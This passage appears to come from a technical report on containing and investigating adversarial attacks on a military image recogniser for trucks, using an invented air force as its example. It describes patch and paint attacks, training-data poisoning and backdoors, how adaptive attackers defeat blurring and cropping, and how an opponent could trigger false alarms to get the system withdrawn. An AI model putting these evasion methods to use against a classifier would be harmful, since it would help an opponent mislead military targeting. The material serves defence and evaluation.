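| 2,000 on roads and positions that friendly forces will use, each read twice | 4,000 |
| 500 in the doubtful sector, each read twice | 1,000 |
| 100 around planned strikes, each read twice | 200 |
| 1,000 on which sensors disagree | 1,000 |
| 2,000 that the recogniser flagged | 2,000 |
| 1,000 at random from the rest | 1,000 |
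| Kept free for commanders' requests | 400 |

If one analyst notices 70% of hidden trucks, two working independently notice up to 91% between them. The real gain is smaller because both tend to miss the same difficult trucks. The formula depends on guesses about where the attacks are, and the random tiles are the only way to discover that those guesses are wrong, even though the formula ranks them low.

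The figure of 9,600 also depends on the analysts still being able to do the job without the software. People who have spent two years confirming boxes drawn by software may be slow to find vehicles in an unmarked photograph. If they need 45 seconds a tile, their capacity falls to 6,400, and they would have to drop a third of the readings in the table.

The Ministry of Defence calls for training on unusual cases that force users back to older ways of working, but it doesn't specify how often people should practise or how well they should perform without the AI. Each month, the air force could have every analyst spend about four hours reading 500 tiles, 50 of them with known trucks, without the recogniser. If an analyst found 45 of the 50 last year and finds 35 now, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. These sessions would also measure the real reading time, which the rest of the plan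 depends on.

### Taking the system out of use

Withdrawing the recogniser prevents it from misleading anyone, whatever the cause of its errors, but also loses the detections it still gets right. In the example, it finds 950 of 1,050 trucks even when the opponent hides 50. Ten analysts who read 9,600 random tiles and noticed 90% of the trucks on them would find about 180. With well-chosen tiles, they might find three times as many, or about half of all the trucks.

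That count strongly favours keeping the system, but it gives every truck equal weight, while an opponent chooses which ones to hide and will probably start with his missile launchers. It also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. A commander who sees "not assessed" on his map knows that he needs a drone, while one who sees an empty road may send the convoy. Losing the recogniser may do less harm than keeping it when the task is to decide whether a road is safe, but losing it is very harmful when the task is to find targets across the whole territory.

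The attacked recogniser should therefore be compared with whatever would replace it. The Ministry of Defence accepts a similar argument when it approves systems, where a team may be able to show that an AI system brings no more risk than the people or technology it replaces. During an incident, the same reasoning can count against withdrawing the recogniser if the replacement is ten tired analysts with a backlog of photographs. The ministry's rule that a system outside acceptable bounds must come out of use doesn't include this comparison, which is another reason to prepare the replacement first.

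Complete withdrawal makes most sense in three situations:

- An intruder can alter any tile he chooses, so no sector is safe.
- Users go on trusting the results despite warnings and bans.
- A weapon acts on the labels before a person can check them.

The burden also grows with time. Keeping ten analysts on duty every day takes at least 14 people working five-day weeks, and their normal work stops. More drones and patrols must check what the recogniser used to cover. The air force can reduce part of this burden by letting the recogniser run where only investigators see its output. They can then use its scores to find the cause, and its flags can still help sort tiles for the analysts.

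### Alarms provoked on purpose

An opponent who understands these rules may try to get the recogniser switched off by making its owners doubt it, which may be much easier than fooling it.

In the invented air force, a normal sector has ten alarms a day, and 25 alarms without an ordinary explanation open an incident. About 15 strange-looking objects, such as painted tarpaulins, could make up the difference. If the opponent puts out 300 of them across 20 sectors, and the air force responds by barring the recogniser from all 20, its analysts have 10,000 extra tiles to read, which is more than they can read in a day. The opponent can then move his real trucks through the other 80 sectors while nobody is making spot checks.

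This scenario follows from the arithmetic rather than from any recorded case. It is still a strong argument against automatic withdrawal, because a fixed number of alarms that switches the system off gives the opponent a way to do so. Several precautions make the trick less rewarding:

- Alarms alone lead only to triage and warnings. A ban needs evidence of actual errors, such as a truck that a patrol saw and the recogniser missed, or a decision so dangerous that doubt is enough.
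- Analysts in a barred sector read the tiles that decisions depend on before they read the rest.
- Every ban has an expiry date, so that the opponent has to keep working to maintain it.
- Some analysts always stay on random checks, however many alarms there are.
- The exact triggers stay secret.

The opponent can still provoke a ban by causing real errors in a few places. Officers who have read about this tactic may start to dismiss every alarm as a provocation, which would help the opponent just as much. A better test is whether the measure would be worth the disruption even if the opponent had provoked the alarms deliberately. Delaying one convoy by two hours usually passes this test, but switching off the recogniser for the whole territory usually does not.

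### Weapons that act on the label

All the measures so far assume that a person decides whether to act on the classifier's label. A drone that picks and attacks its own targets acts without that decision, and it may attack before anyone has time to issue a warning.

The main US text is *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires testing, training and procedures to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or obtain operator input before continuing. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the area limit is new and that "provide sufficient confidence" is weaker than the earlier "ensure". The rule on operator input is stricter than in the 2012 edition, which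 required weapons only to "seek" it. Read literally, the old wording might have let a weapon continue after a request went unanswered.

This rule offers little direct protection against a misled recogniser. If a drone mistakes a farm lorry for a military truck inside the right area and at the right time, it has stayed within both limits. The 2012 edition listed decoys and spoofing among the causes of weapon failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and under the 2023 edition, weapons are expected to work against opponents who adapt. But these provisions mostly concern design and testing before use. For protection during an attack, a commander could use the directive's reference to other operational constraints to add one, for example that the drone breaks off if its thermal camera image doesn't match the label.

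Asking the operator also requires a working radio link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the operator. Under the US rule, a jammed drone with an uncertain target would have to end its attack. An opponent could exploit this by combining strange paint with jamming, although a wasted flight is usually much less harmful than a strike on the wrong people.

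The 2023 wording of the US policy on autonomous weapons may be out of date, so it needs checking before use. A presidential memorandum from early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, which made the new edition due in early September, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. Under the revised targeting doctrine, AI would start actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, though a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

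The UK's JSP 936 has no equivalent clause. The Ministry of Defence relies on "meaningful human control", which it wants people to exercise through involvement suited to the context, and on the general rule about taking faulty systems out of use. Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, told Parliament that humans must be involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Neither text specifies what a weapon should do mid-attack if its label for the target becomes doubtful. Semafor reports that UK defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, so the policy may loosen.

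An air force can specify in its containment plan how limits on a ground recogniser apply to its own drones. If it bars the recogniser from identifying trucks in sector 41, any drone that carries the same model should lose permission to attack trucks there without an operator's approval. Staff have to make that change before take-off, because they may not be able to contact the drone afterwards.

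## Temporary changes to the model and its inputs

Engineers can change the model or process images before they reach it, whereas warnings, second sources and bans leave the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point out that most countermeasures for AI are software patches, and that updating a model against a specific attack is often trivial once somebody has detected it. But on the first day of an incident, the invented air force has seen the model miss a handful of trucks and has not identified an attack. Any change its engineers can make within hours or days is a stopgap until investigators find the cause and developers can retrain the model.

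### Returning to an earlier version

Rollback means going back to an earlier version of the software. It does not reduce speed, and accuracy returns to whatever the old version achieved. It helps only if the fault came with a recent change, such as a bad update, an altered threshold or a tampered model file.

Engineers can check whether rolling back to the previous model will help. Suppose the air force installed a new model on Monday night, and the recogniser has missed trucks on one supply road since Tuesday. The engineers run both versions on the 250 stored tiles that show the road, which takes a few seconds. If the old version finds the trucks, rolling back will help. If both versions miss them, the update probably did not cause the problem. A good result for the old version doesn't prove that the update was faulty, because an opponent may have designed an attack for the new model that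 happens not to work on the old one. Rolling back would still help in that case, though perhaps not for long.

Restoring an old version of the model also restores its faults. If Monday's model was the first one trained on striped trucks, the restored version will miss those trucks again. The preprocessing software and the threshold have to be rolled back with the model, since a score of 0.50 may mean different things in different versions.

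Rollback is least useful against poisoning. If an opponent planted a backdoor in the training data two years ago, every later version may contain it, and nobody knows which version was the last clean one. An intruder may also have altered the stored copies. Before reinstalling one, engineers should compare its hash with the one recorded at release and kept on a separate system.

### Swapping in a spare model

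Zhang and colleagues tested a defence they call shelved models, for use when an opponent steals a model. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on each and puts one into service. If he learns that an opponent has stolen it, he replaces it with one of the others. The opponent no longer has a copy of the model in use, so his white-box attack becomes a weaker black-box attack.

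The drawback is that each model learns from less data. In the team's CIFAR-10 test, a model trained on all the data was 18% accurate under a black-box attack and 8% accurate under a white-box one. Three models each trained on a third of the data were only 10% to 12% accurate under the black-box attack. Swapping models after a theft would therefore gain two to four percentage points over the full-data model's 8%, but the air force would be using a worse model until then. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting the data generally does more harm than good, except perhaps where a white-box attack is very likely.

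This result is a reason not to split the data, but an air force can still keep a spare model by training a different type of network on all its data. Kumar and Agarwal tested ten networks with patches that other researchers had optimised against three of them. VGG-16, an older type of network, was not among the three, but its accuracy still fell from 78% to 46%. Two transformers fell only from 85% to 83% and from 86% to 84%.

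A transformer therefore looks like a promising backup for an older type of recogniser, although nobody had optimised these patches against a transformer. An opponent who learns about the backup could optimise patches against it. A backup trained on the same photographs as the original will probably miss the same striped trucks, whatever its design.

### Versions built to differ

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, studied how to keep a service running after an opponent has stolen its model. Replacing the model was not enough. Even between versions that the team had deliberately trained to differ, 86.6% of attacks carried over on average. Their system, Neo, therefore adds a filter that recognises attacks made for a stolen version:

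1. Developers train each version on the normal pictures plus computer-generated pictures of unrelated things, with a different set under each label. The versions agree on normal pictures but differ slightly elsewhere.
2. After a theft, the owner puts a new version into service and keeps the stolen one running beside it.
3. For each incoming picture, the software takes the new version's label and checks whether the stolen version supports that label much more strongly. If so, somebody probably designed the picture on the stolen version.

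The score for the third step is

Δ(x) = maxⱼ [ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(Fⱼ(x), y)]

Here y is the new version's label, Fⱼ is the j-th stolen version, and the loss ℓ is −ln of the probability that a version assigns to y. Suppose the recogniser has ten labels and an attack makes it output "empty field". The stolen version gives that label a probability of 0.99, a loss of 0.01, and the new version gives it 0.30, a loss of 1.20. The score is 1.20 − 0.01 = 1.19. For a clean picture where the stolen version's probability is 0.95 and the new version's is 0.93, the score is 0.02.

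After one theft, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. An opponent who steals several versions can design attacks that work on all of them but fit each one less closely. After seven thefts, the filter caught 81% of such attacks on CIFAR-10. Shan and colleagues counted a model as recovered while no more than 20% of attacks succeeded. By that standard, Neo remained effective through about seven to ten thefts. It did better against stronger attacks because they fit the stolen model more closely.

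The extra training reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The effect on speed was larger, because every picture also has to go through all the stolen versions. On ImageNet, the time per picture rose from 13 milliseconds to 91 after seven thefts. At that rate, the air force's 50,000 tiles would take 76 minutes instead of 11.

Neo's developers tried seven adaptive attacks, and the best reduced the number of thefts that Neo could survive by 1.7. Most defences have a worse record, but the developers ran these tests themselves, and they expect that somebody could design stronger attacks.

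Neo has other limits for an air force. Each version of the model has to be trained from scratch, so spare versions should be ready before one is stolen. If a drone carried the filter, a crash would expose the current version and all the earlier ones at once, so the filter should stay at the ground station. The tests covered faint changes to image files but not patches or paint.

Attacks may also be harder to detect when there are few labels. A version's loss for its own top label can't exceed 2.3 with ten labels, or 0.69 with two. Clean CIFAR-10 pictures scored up to about 0.5, which would leave little room to separate attacks if there were only two labels, such as "truck" and "no truck". The paper tested no task with fewer than seven labels.

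### Blurring, compression and random cropping

Software can blur, compress or randomly crop an image before the classifier processes it. Each step takes little time and needs no access to the model, so it can be used with a contractor's sealed product. Mild blurring or compression, as in feature squeezing, can disrupt a faint digital attack and still let the classifier label the image correctly. A random crop shifts the attacker's pattern by an unpredictable amount.

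Blurring harms recognition more when objects cover fewer pixels. At ten centimetres per pixel, a truck of 8 by 2.5 metres covers 80 by 25 pixels and should survive a light blur. If the software shrinks the tile to a quarter of its width and height, the truck covers about 20 by 6 pixels, and a recogniser trained on sharp images may miss the blurred truck even when there is no attack.

Shrinking images can still be useful against patches. If running several models at different scales takes too many resources, Zhang and colleagues recommend a single model that works at the smallest possible scale, which forces the opponent to build much larger patches. They also tested shuffling the pixels, an extreme form of preprocessing. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%. Shuffling is no use as an emergency measure because a network has to be trained on shuffled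 images first.

All these steps have a poor record under adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about a blur can account for it, and he can counter random cropping by designing a pattern that works on average over many crops. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past seven published defences in 2018, including some that cropped, compressed or resized the picture. Shan and colleagues describe the seven as relying on "gradient obfuscation", meaning they hid the information attackers normally use without removing the weakness. A blur may still help for a few days if the opponent doesn't know about it.

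Adding random noise is worse, because it makes patches more effective. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests, noise raised the patches' success rate from under 1% to between 4% and 6% even against one of the transformers.

### Cleaning images with generative models

A generative model learns to produce pictures like those in its training data. A defence can use one to clean an image by replacing it with a similar image that the model can produce, which is meant to remove the attack. MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, did this with a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, but Carlini and Wagner defeated it the same year.

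A related method cuts out a suspected patch and fills the hole from its surroundings. *IPG* (2025), a paper on training against patches, describes an early version by Hayes based on watermark-removal techniques. According to *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), Chiang and colleagues later showed that this version fails against an attacker who knows how it works. More recent methods use diffusion models, which remove noise from a picture in many small steps. Because Hayes's version failed in this way, an air force should ask outsiders to test any newer method with attacks designed to defeat it before relying on it.

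Cleaning is also slow because it takes many steps. At one second a tile, a day's tiles would need 14 hours on one processor. More worryingly, a generative model can invent or remove objects. A dark shape at the edge of a wood may be a truck under a net, and cleaning could replace it with trees. Analysts should therefore always see the raw image, and nobody should approve a strike on the basis of a cleaned one.

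### Limiting queries and withholding scores

If outsiders can submit pictures, the air force can limit how many each account sends and return the label without a confidence score. An opponent who sees the score fall from 0.62 to 0.60 knows that his last change helped. With the label alone, he learns nothing until it changes, so he needs more queries.

Hiding confidence scores and limiting queries per account slow an attack but don't prevent it. Some published attacks need only the predicted labels, and attackers can easily get around the limit by spreading queries across accounts. If an attack takes 1,000 queries and the limit is 100 a day, it takes ten days with one account but only one day with ten stolen accounts.

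Neither measure affects the recogniser's accuracy or speed. Withholding scores from everyone would hurt the air force's own users, who need the scores to apply different thresholds to convoys and strikes, so it makes more sense to withhold them only from outside accounts. Both measures are useless once an opponent has a copy of the model. Shan and colleagues note that defences against black-box attacks "fail by design" in that situation.

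### Masking out a patch

PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture in turn and compares the answers. It works with any image classifier, and its developers proved that it gives the right answer on certain pictures whatever patch the attacker uses. It proceeds as follows:

1. The software prepares a set of square masks at fixed positions, normally six rows of six. They overlap enough that any patch up to an assumed size lies completely under at least one mask.
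2. In the first round, it runs the classifier 36 times, with a different mask on the picture each time. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
3. If they disagree, it starts a second round. It takes a mask that produced a minority answer, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If every result still matches the minority answer, the software returns that answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries the next one.
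4. If no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose a roof patch makes the classifier output "no truck". In the first round, 35 masks leave some of the patch visible and give "no truck", while one covers it and gives "truck". In the second round, the patch stays covered, so all 36 results are "truck". The software therefore returns "truck", even though only one of the 36 first-round masks gave that result.

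An attacker might try to get a wrong label accepted in the second round. Suppose the classifier labels the image "building" when the first mask misses the patch. One of the added masks will then cover the patch, the classifier will label the image "truck", and the disagreement will eliminate "building".

This reasoning holds only if the classifier is right on the clean picture under every possible pair of masks. With 36 masks, testers have to check 666 combinations for each picture. The certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass. An attacker who keeps to the assumed patch size cannot push accuracy on the test pictures below this figure, even with full knowledge of the model and the defence.

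Xiang and colleagues got their best results on ImageNet with a transformer. With the defence set up to handle a patch covering 2% of the picture, the transformer labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 26% for the best earlier method.

| Patch on an ImageNet picture | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 66% |
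| One square, 2% | 62% |
| One square, 3% | 59% |
| One square, 25% | 21% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% (500 pictures) | 50% |
| Two squares, 1% each (500 pictures) | 46% |

The defence is slow. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per picture, which comes to more than nine hours for the air force's tiles on one graphics processor. The fastest setting took 79 milliseconds per picture, but certified accuracy fell to 44%.

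### What the guarantee assumes

The defender has to guess the largest patch he will meet. If the real patch is bigger, it sticks out from under every mask and the guarantee fails. Guessing too high is safer but makes the masks larger. For a picture n pixels wide, an assumed patch width p and k masks per row, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

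where the brackets mean rounding up. On a 224-pixel picture with a 32-pixel patch and k = 6, s is 33 and m is 64.

A certified accuracy of 62% predicts how the system will do on many similar pictures, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is right about an individual picture in the field. Checking that requires the right label, which an air force using the classifier doesn't have.

Aerial tiles cause a more serious problem. For a 500-pixel tile and a patch 12 pixels long, the formula gives masks of 93 by 93 pixels. A truck covers 80 by 25 pixels, so two neighbouring masks can often hide it completely. Most tiles with a truck would probably fail certification because the classifier couldn't recognise the hidden truck.

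Cutting each tile into 25 windows of 100 by 100 pixels would help, because the masks would shrink to 26 pixels and each would hide about a third of the truck. But the first round would take 900 runs per tile. At 13 milliseconds a run, one processor would need almost a week to process a day's photographs. Extra windows would also be needed for trucks on the border between two windows.

Traffic signs have the same weakness, because a mask can hide the small symbol in the middle. According to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs. Training the classifier with the defence's own masks, mostly near the centre, raised this to between 53.5% and 60%. Accuracy under real patches rose from about 74% to between 81% and 86%, so the guarantee can be far below what a defence achieves.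 The results also show that masking works much better if developers train the classifier for it before an incident.

### Newer masking methods

Later work removes some of these restrictions. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to the network's intermediate features instead of the picture, which is meant to save computing time. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds to classifiers that give a picture several labels, which suits a tile with trucks and a tractor. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) is a certified defence against patches that hide objects from systems that draw boxes around them.

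*CertMask* (2025) aims to improve the arrangement of the masks. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch when the system is in service, the case that matters most to an air force. If this works on aerial images, it would fill the largest gap in PatchCleanser's guarantee. *IPG* calls comprehensive defence against patches "an elusive goal", and none of these papers claims to have achieved it.

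An air force with analysts on duty may need only an alarm rather than the correct label. Minority Reports, an older masking method, raises an alarm when the classifier's answers for masked copies of a picture disagree. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, it could certify up to 74% of pictures, because raising an alarm is easier than recovering the correct label. However, an opponent can trigger alarms on purpose.

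### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against faint changes spread over the whole picture. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the best-known form of the guarantee in 2019. The answer can't change as long as the total change to the picture stays below the radius

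R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. In practice, p_A has to be a cautious low estimate and p_B a cautious high one. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

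With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

With two labels, the attacker has to lower the winning label's share from 90% to 50% to change the answer. Because the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = 0.5, the attacker has to move the picture at least 1.28 standard deviations, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64, even in the direction that lowers the share fastest.

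This radius is tiny for a large picture. A total change of 0.64, spread evenly over the 750,000 numbers in a tile, shifts each number by less than a fifth of one of the 255 brightness steps. The faint pattern that van Lier and colleagues at TNO added to military video changed each pixel by up to 3% of its range. On a tile, that could add up to a total change of about 26, or 40 times the radius.

Stronger noise would increase σ, but it would also make trucks harder to recognise and lower p_A. Noise of 0.5 is already half the full brightness range, so developers would have to train the recogniser on noisy pictures first. With 1,000 noisy copies per tile at 13 milliseconds each, one day's tiles would take a single processor 7.5 days of continuous work, or about a week and a half with overheads. The method is therefore of little use in an emergency, except perhaps for a few important tiles.

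### Why neither guarantee covers a repainted truck

PatchCleanser works because its masks can cover the patch and leave enough of the truck visible for the classifier to recognise. When paint covers the whole truck, any mask that hides the paint also hides the truck, so larger masks do not help.

Smoothing fails against repainting because the change is too large. A truck of 80 by 25 pixels covers 6,000 values in the tile, three per pixel. If black and white stripes change each value by 0.5, the total change is 0.5 × √6,000 ≈ 39, about 60 times the radius in the example.

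Both guarantees also cover only limited changes to a clean picture that the model labels correctly. If the training photographs contained no striped trucks, the model may mislabel one even in a clean picture. The first snow may cause the same problem. A good plywood decoy looks like a truck whichever part of the picture is masked. The strongest mathematical defences therefore don't address the attack that the air force has most reason to expect.

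### Matching the measure to the suspected cause

| Suspected cause | Measure to try | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update or altered setting | Roll back the model, preprocessing and threshold together | Loses recent improvements |
| Tampered model file or recent backdoor | Reinstall an earlier version with a verified hash | Fails if the tampering is older than that version |
| Stolen model and faint digital changes | New version with a filter (Shan and colleagues), or a spare of another type | Needs preparation; the filter gets slower with each theft |
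| Faint changes, origin unknown | Light blur or compression | Small objects may vanish; easy to defeat once known |
| Printed patch | Spare of another type, or masking | Masks can hide small vehicles; 79 to 672 milliseconds per picture (Xiang and colleagues) |
| Repeated queries from outside | Limit queries and withhold scores | No use if the opponent has the model |
| Striped paint, decoys or snow | None of these; rely on analysts and other sensors until developers can retrain | Analysts' time |

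When the cause is unknown, engineers can try several measures on copies of the stored tiles to see which ones restore detection of the missed trucks. The results can also help investigators find the cause. If the model detects the trucks after a light blur, somebody may have altered the image files. If the old model detects them and the new one doesn't, the update is worth examining.

### Testing an emergency change before it goes live

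A hurried fix can cause a second failure. Suppose engineers add a blur that brings back six missing trucks on one road, and nobody notices that it also makes the recogniser miss motorcycles in the other 99 sectors. The air force then has two problems and will probably blame the opponent for both. Before a change goes live, engineers should run at least these tests:

- **Ordinary trucks.** They run the old and new systems on the same 1,000 stored trucks and count the differences. If the change loses 30 trucks and gains 10, the loss is almost certainly real, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 450 times.
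- **Trucks from the incident.** If the new system finds all six known trucks, this only shows with 95% confidence that it finds at least 61% of such trucks. Engineers who adjusted the fix until it found those six have shown even less, so they should keep some of the known cases aside.
- **Empty tiles.** If the number of flagged tiles rises from 2,000 to 4,000, analysts have nearly 17 more hours of reading a day at 30 seconds a tile.
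- **Speed.** A fix that works on 250 tiles may still fall behind on 50,000. The test needs a full day's load on the real computers.
- **Alarms.** They reset the attack detector's threshold on clean tiles and test it again.
- **Deliberate attack.** Somebody who didn't build the fix should spend at least an afternoon trying to defeat it.

The test tiles should come from several seasons and include small, painted and partly hidden vehicles. At 13 milliseconds per tile, running 6,000 of them through two versions takes under three minutes. A few people can then review the differences in half a day. This delay does little harm because analysts are already reading the tiles in the doubtful sector.

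After the tests, the new system can run beside the old one on live images for several hours while nobody acts on its results. Then it can take over one sector, and later the rest. The old system has to stay installed so that the shift supervisor can switch back within minutes, and someone should practise the switch beforehand.

Engineers should make one change at a time. If they lower the threshold and add a blur on the same evening, and the classifier then detects the trucks it had been missing, investigators won't know which change was responsible.

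## Finding the cause and returning to service

Several different causes can make a recogniser miss the same six trucks, so investigators need a test for each cause whose result would differ if that cause were absent. They should include mundane causes, since only one in twenty of the public incidents that Brennen summarises involved an attacker. They should also look beyond the model. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people have focused too much on it. Opponents can also interfere with the environment, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between them.

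### A test for each cause

To check whether an intruder altered the images, investigators compare file hashes at each point from the aircraft to the server. Preprocessing changes every file legitimately, so for that step they rerun the archived software on the raw image and compare the output with the stored one. The first unexplained difference shows where to look for the intruder. If everything matches, nobody changed the images after the first hash unless they also replaced the stored hashes. Somebody could still have tampered with the camera itself.

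To test for a physical pattern, investigators photograph the object from another angle, cover the pattern, and replace it with a plain panel of the same size. Enemy trucks are out of reach, so the air force has to run most of these tests with copies of the pattern on its own trucks. If the recogniser also misses a truck with a plain panel, as often happened in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the design of the pattern probably doesn't matter much. But a copy made from an aerial photograph lacks fine detail, so a harmless copy doesn't prove that the original was harmless.

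A thermal image can help to identify paint as the reason a truck was missed, because paint doesn't hide an engine's heat. Canvas can block both heat and light, so a truck missing from both the thermal and visible-light images may still have been physically hidden.

Distribution shift is easy to suspect because new images always differ from the training images in some way, but a difference alone doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Investigators have to reproduce the failure by putting one of their own trucks in the suspected conditions, such as fresh snow or low sun. Even if the failure recurs, an opponent may have chosen those conditions on purpose.

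If investigators suspect that a model was poisoned or backdoored, the quickest check is to compare the hash of its weights with the one recorded at release. This catches tampering after release but not poisoning during training. They can also run a clean reference model, trained by a different team on different data, on the same image tiles. If it finds the trucks that the suspect model missed, the fault probably lies in the suspect model or its training, though not necessarily in sabotage. Investigators can also search the training data, but they don't know what the trigger looks like, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

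Errors caused by a sensor fault should disappear when another camera photographs the same ground, unless the fault is intermittent. Errors caused by a software change should show up when engineers compare the old and new versions before a rollback. Neither test rules out an attack that works only on the current camera or version.

### How well poisoning works, and how to find it

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) is a TNO study of poisoning in military vehicle recognition. The researchers collected 1,456 public pictures containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to a share of the training pictures and changed the labels to "military truck", to teach the model to associate the patch with trucks. They trained two object-detection models this way, with nine patch sizes.

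The table gives the range across patch sizes. Attack success is the share of patched test pictures that the model wrongly labelled as trucks. F1 combines missed objects and false detections into one score, which was 94% to 95% without poisoning.

| Model | Training pictures poisoned | Attack success | F1 on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
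| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack needed an enormous amount of poisoned data and made the models visibly worse. The poisoned models labelled many clean pictures as trucks, often about as many as patched ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would catch them. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels in the poisoned data, rather than the patch, caused most of the errors. But they warn that stealthier attacks on whole-image classifiers need far less poisoned data, and that the danger would be much greater if somebody adapted them to object detection.

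Their search method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds familiar content well and strange content badly. The software measures the rebuilding error eᵢ at each pixel i, averages it over every window w of 25 by 25 pixels, and takes the largest average as the picture's score:

s(x) = max_w mean_{i in w} eᵢ(x)

The detector flags a picture if its score lies in the extreme upper range of window errors from clean pictures. The team trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs from COCO and needed only 99 checked military pictures to set the normal range. A user has to set the cut-off, and the team suggests at least the 95th percentile. The percentile refers to single windows, and a picture of 320 by 320 pixels has 87,616 overlapping ones, so a cut-off at the 95th percentile doesn't mean that 5% of clean pictures will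 raise a false alarm.

AutoDetect reached an AUC of 94% on the military pictures and 97% on both everyday collections. PAD, an existing patch-removal method, reached 90% on the military pictures but only 63% on COCO. Three methods from industrial inspection did no better than guessing on COCO, probably because factory pictures resemble each other far more than street scenes do.

Small patches are a serious gap. With its normal window size, AutoDetect's AUC on COCO was 53% for patches 15 pixels wide and 50% for patches 10 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter. But in their own test at a 30% poisoning rate, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success of any size against YOLOv10. (The wrong labels may have caused that too.)

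Suppose the air force has 100,000 training pictures, 50 of them poisoned. If the scores of clean and poisoned pictures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 94% means catching about 71% of poisoned pictures at a false alarm rate of 5%. The search would flag about 36 poisoned pictures and 5,000 clean ones. At ten seconds each, people could check them all in 14 hours, which is reasonable for a job done once per training set.

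Screening the training pictures with an autoencoder would not settle whether the model has a backdoor. The team that tested this method added the patches digitally, most of its pictures showed vehicles from the ground, and nobody tested whether a model trained without the flagged pictures would be free of the backdoor. The method could also miss a trigger that is an ordinary object, such as a green tarpaulin, because an autoencoder can rebuild it accurately.

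### The trucks in sector 41

In the invented air force, analysts have reread nine days of tiles from sector 41 and found 40 missed trucks. Before testing anything, the investigators write down how likely each explanation seems. After each test, they multiply every figure by the chance of getting that result if the explanation were true:

P(cause | result) ∝ P(cause) × P(result | cause)

They then rescale the figures to add up to 100%. The table lists a pattern designed against the model separately from an appearance that is merely unfamiliar, such as new paint, whether or not anyone meant it to cause errors.

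| Latest result | Altered data | Sensor fault | Unfamiliar appearance | Backdoor | Designed pattern | Software change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 35% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| All hashes match | 3% | 30% | 22% | 22% | 15% | 7% |
| Another aircraft and older software miss the trucks too | 2% | 5% | 39% | 31% | 21% | 1% |
| Reference model finds 34 of 40 | 2% | 2% | 15% | 54% | 24% | 2% |
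| Plain sheet hides trucks about as well as a copied one | 1% | under 1% | 60% | 27% | 12% | 1% |
| Training pictures lack covered cabs | under 1% | under 1% | 90% | 5% | 4% | under 1% |

Altered data is the most likely explanation at first because the trucks look normal on the screen. The first test finds that all the hashes match. That would happen only about one time in twenty if somebody had altered the images, so the result nearly eliminates this explanation. A sensor fault is now the most likely cause, since the aircraft that covers the sector came back from maintenance with a new lens nine days ago. But the recogniser misses the trucks again when a second aircraft photographs the road, which counts against a sensor fault.

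The reference model then finds 34 of the 40 trucks. The investigators consider this result 90% likely if the cause is a backdoor but only 20% likely if it is an unfamiliar appearance, which should make both models miss trucks. A backdoor is now the most likely cause, at 54%. A team in a hurry might stop investigating here and accuse the supplier.

An analyst enlarges the tiles and notices that a printed canvas sheet covers the cab of each truck as well as the load, which had seemed too ordinary to report. The air force tests this on 20 of its own trucks. The recogniser detects 19 of them when they are uncovered, four when they are under a copy of the sheet, and five when they are under a plain sheet of the same size. The print appears to add little to the effect of covering the truck, though 20 trucks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

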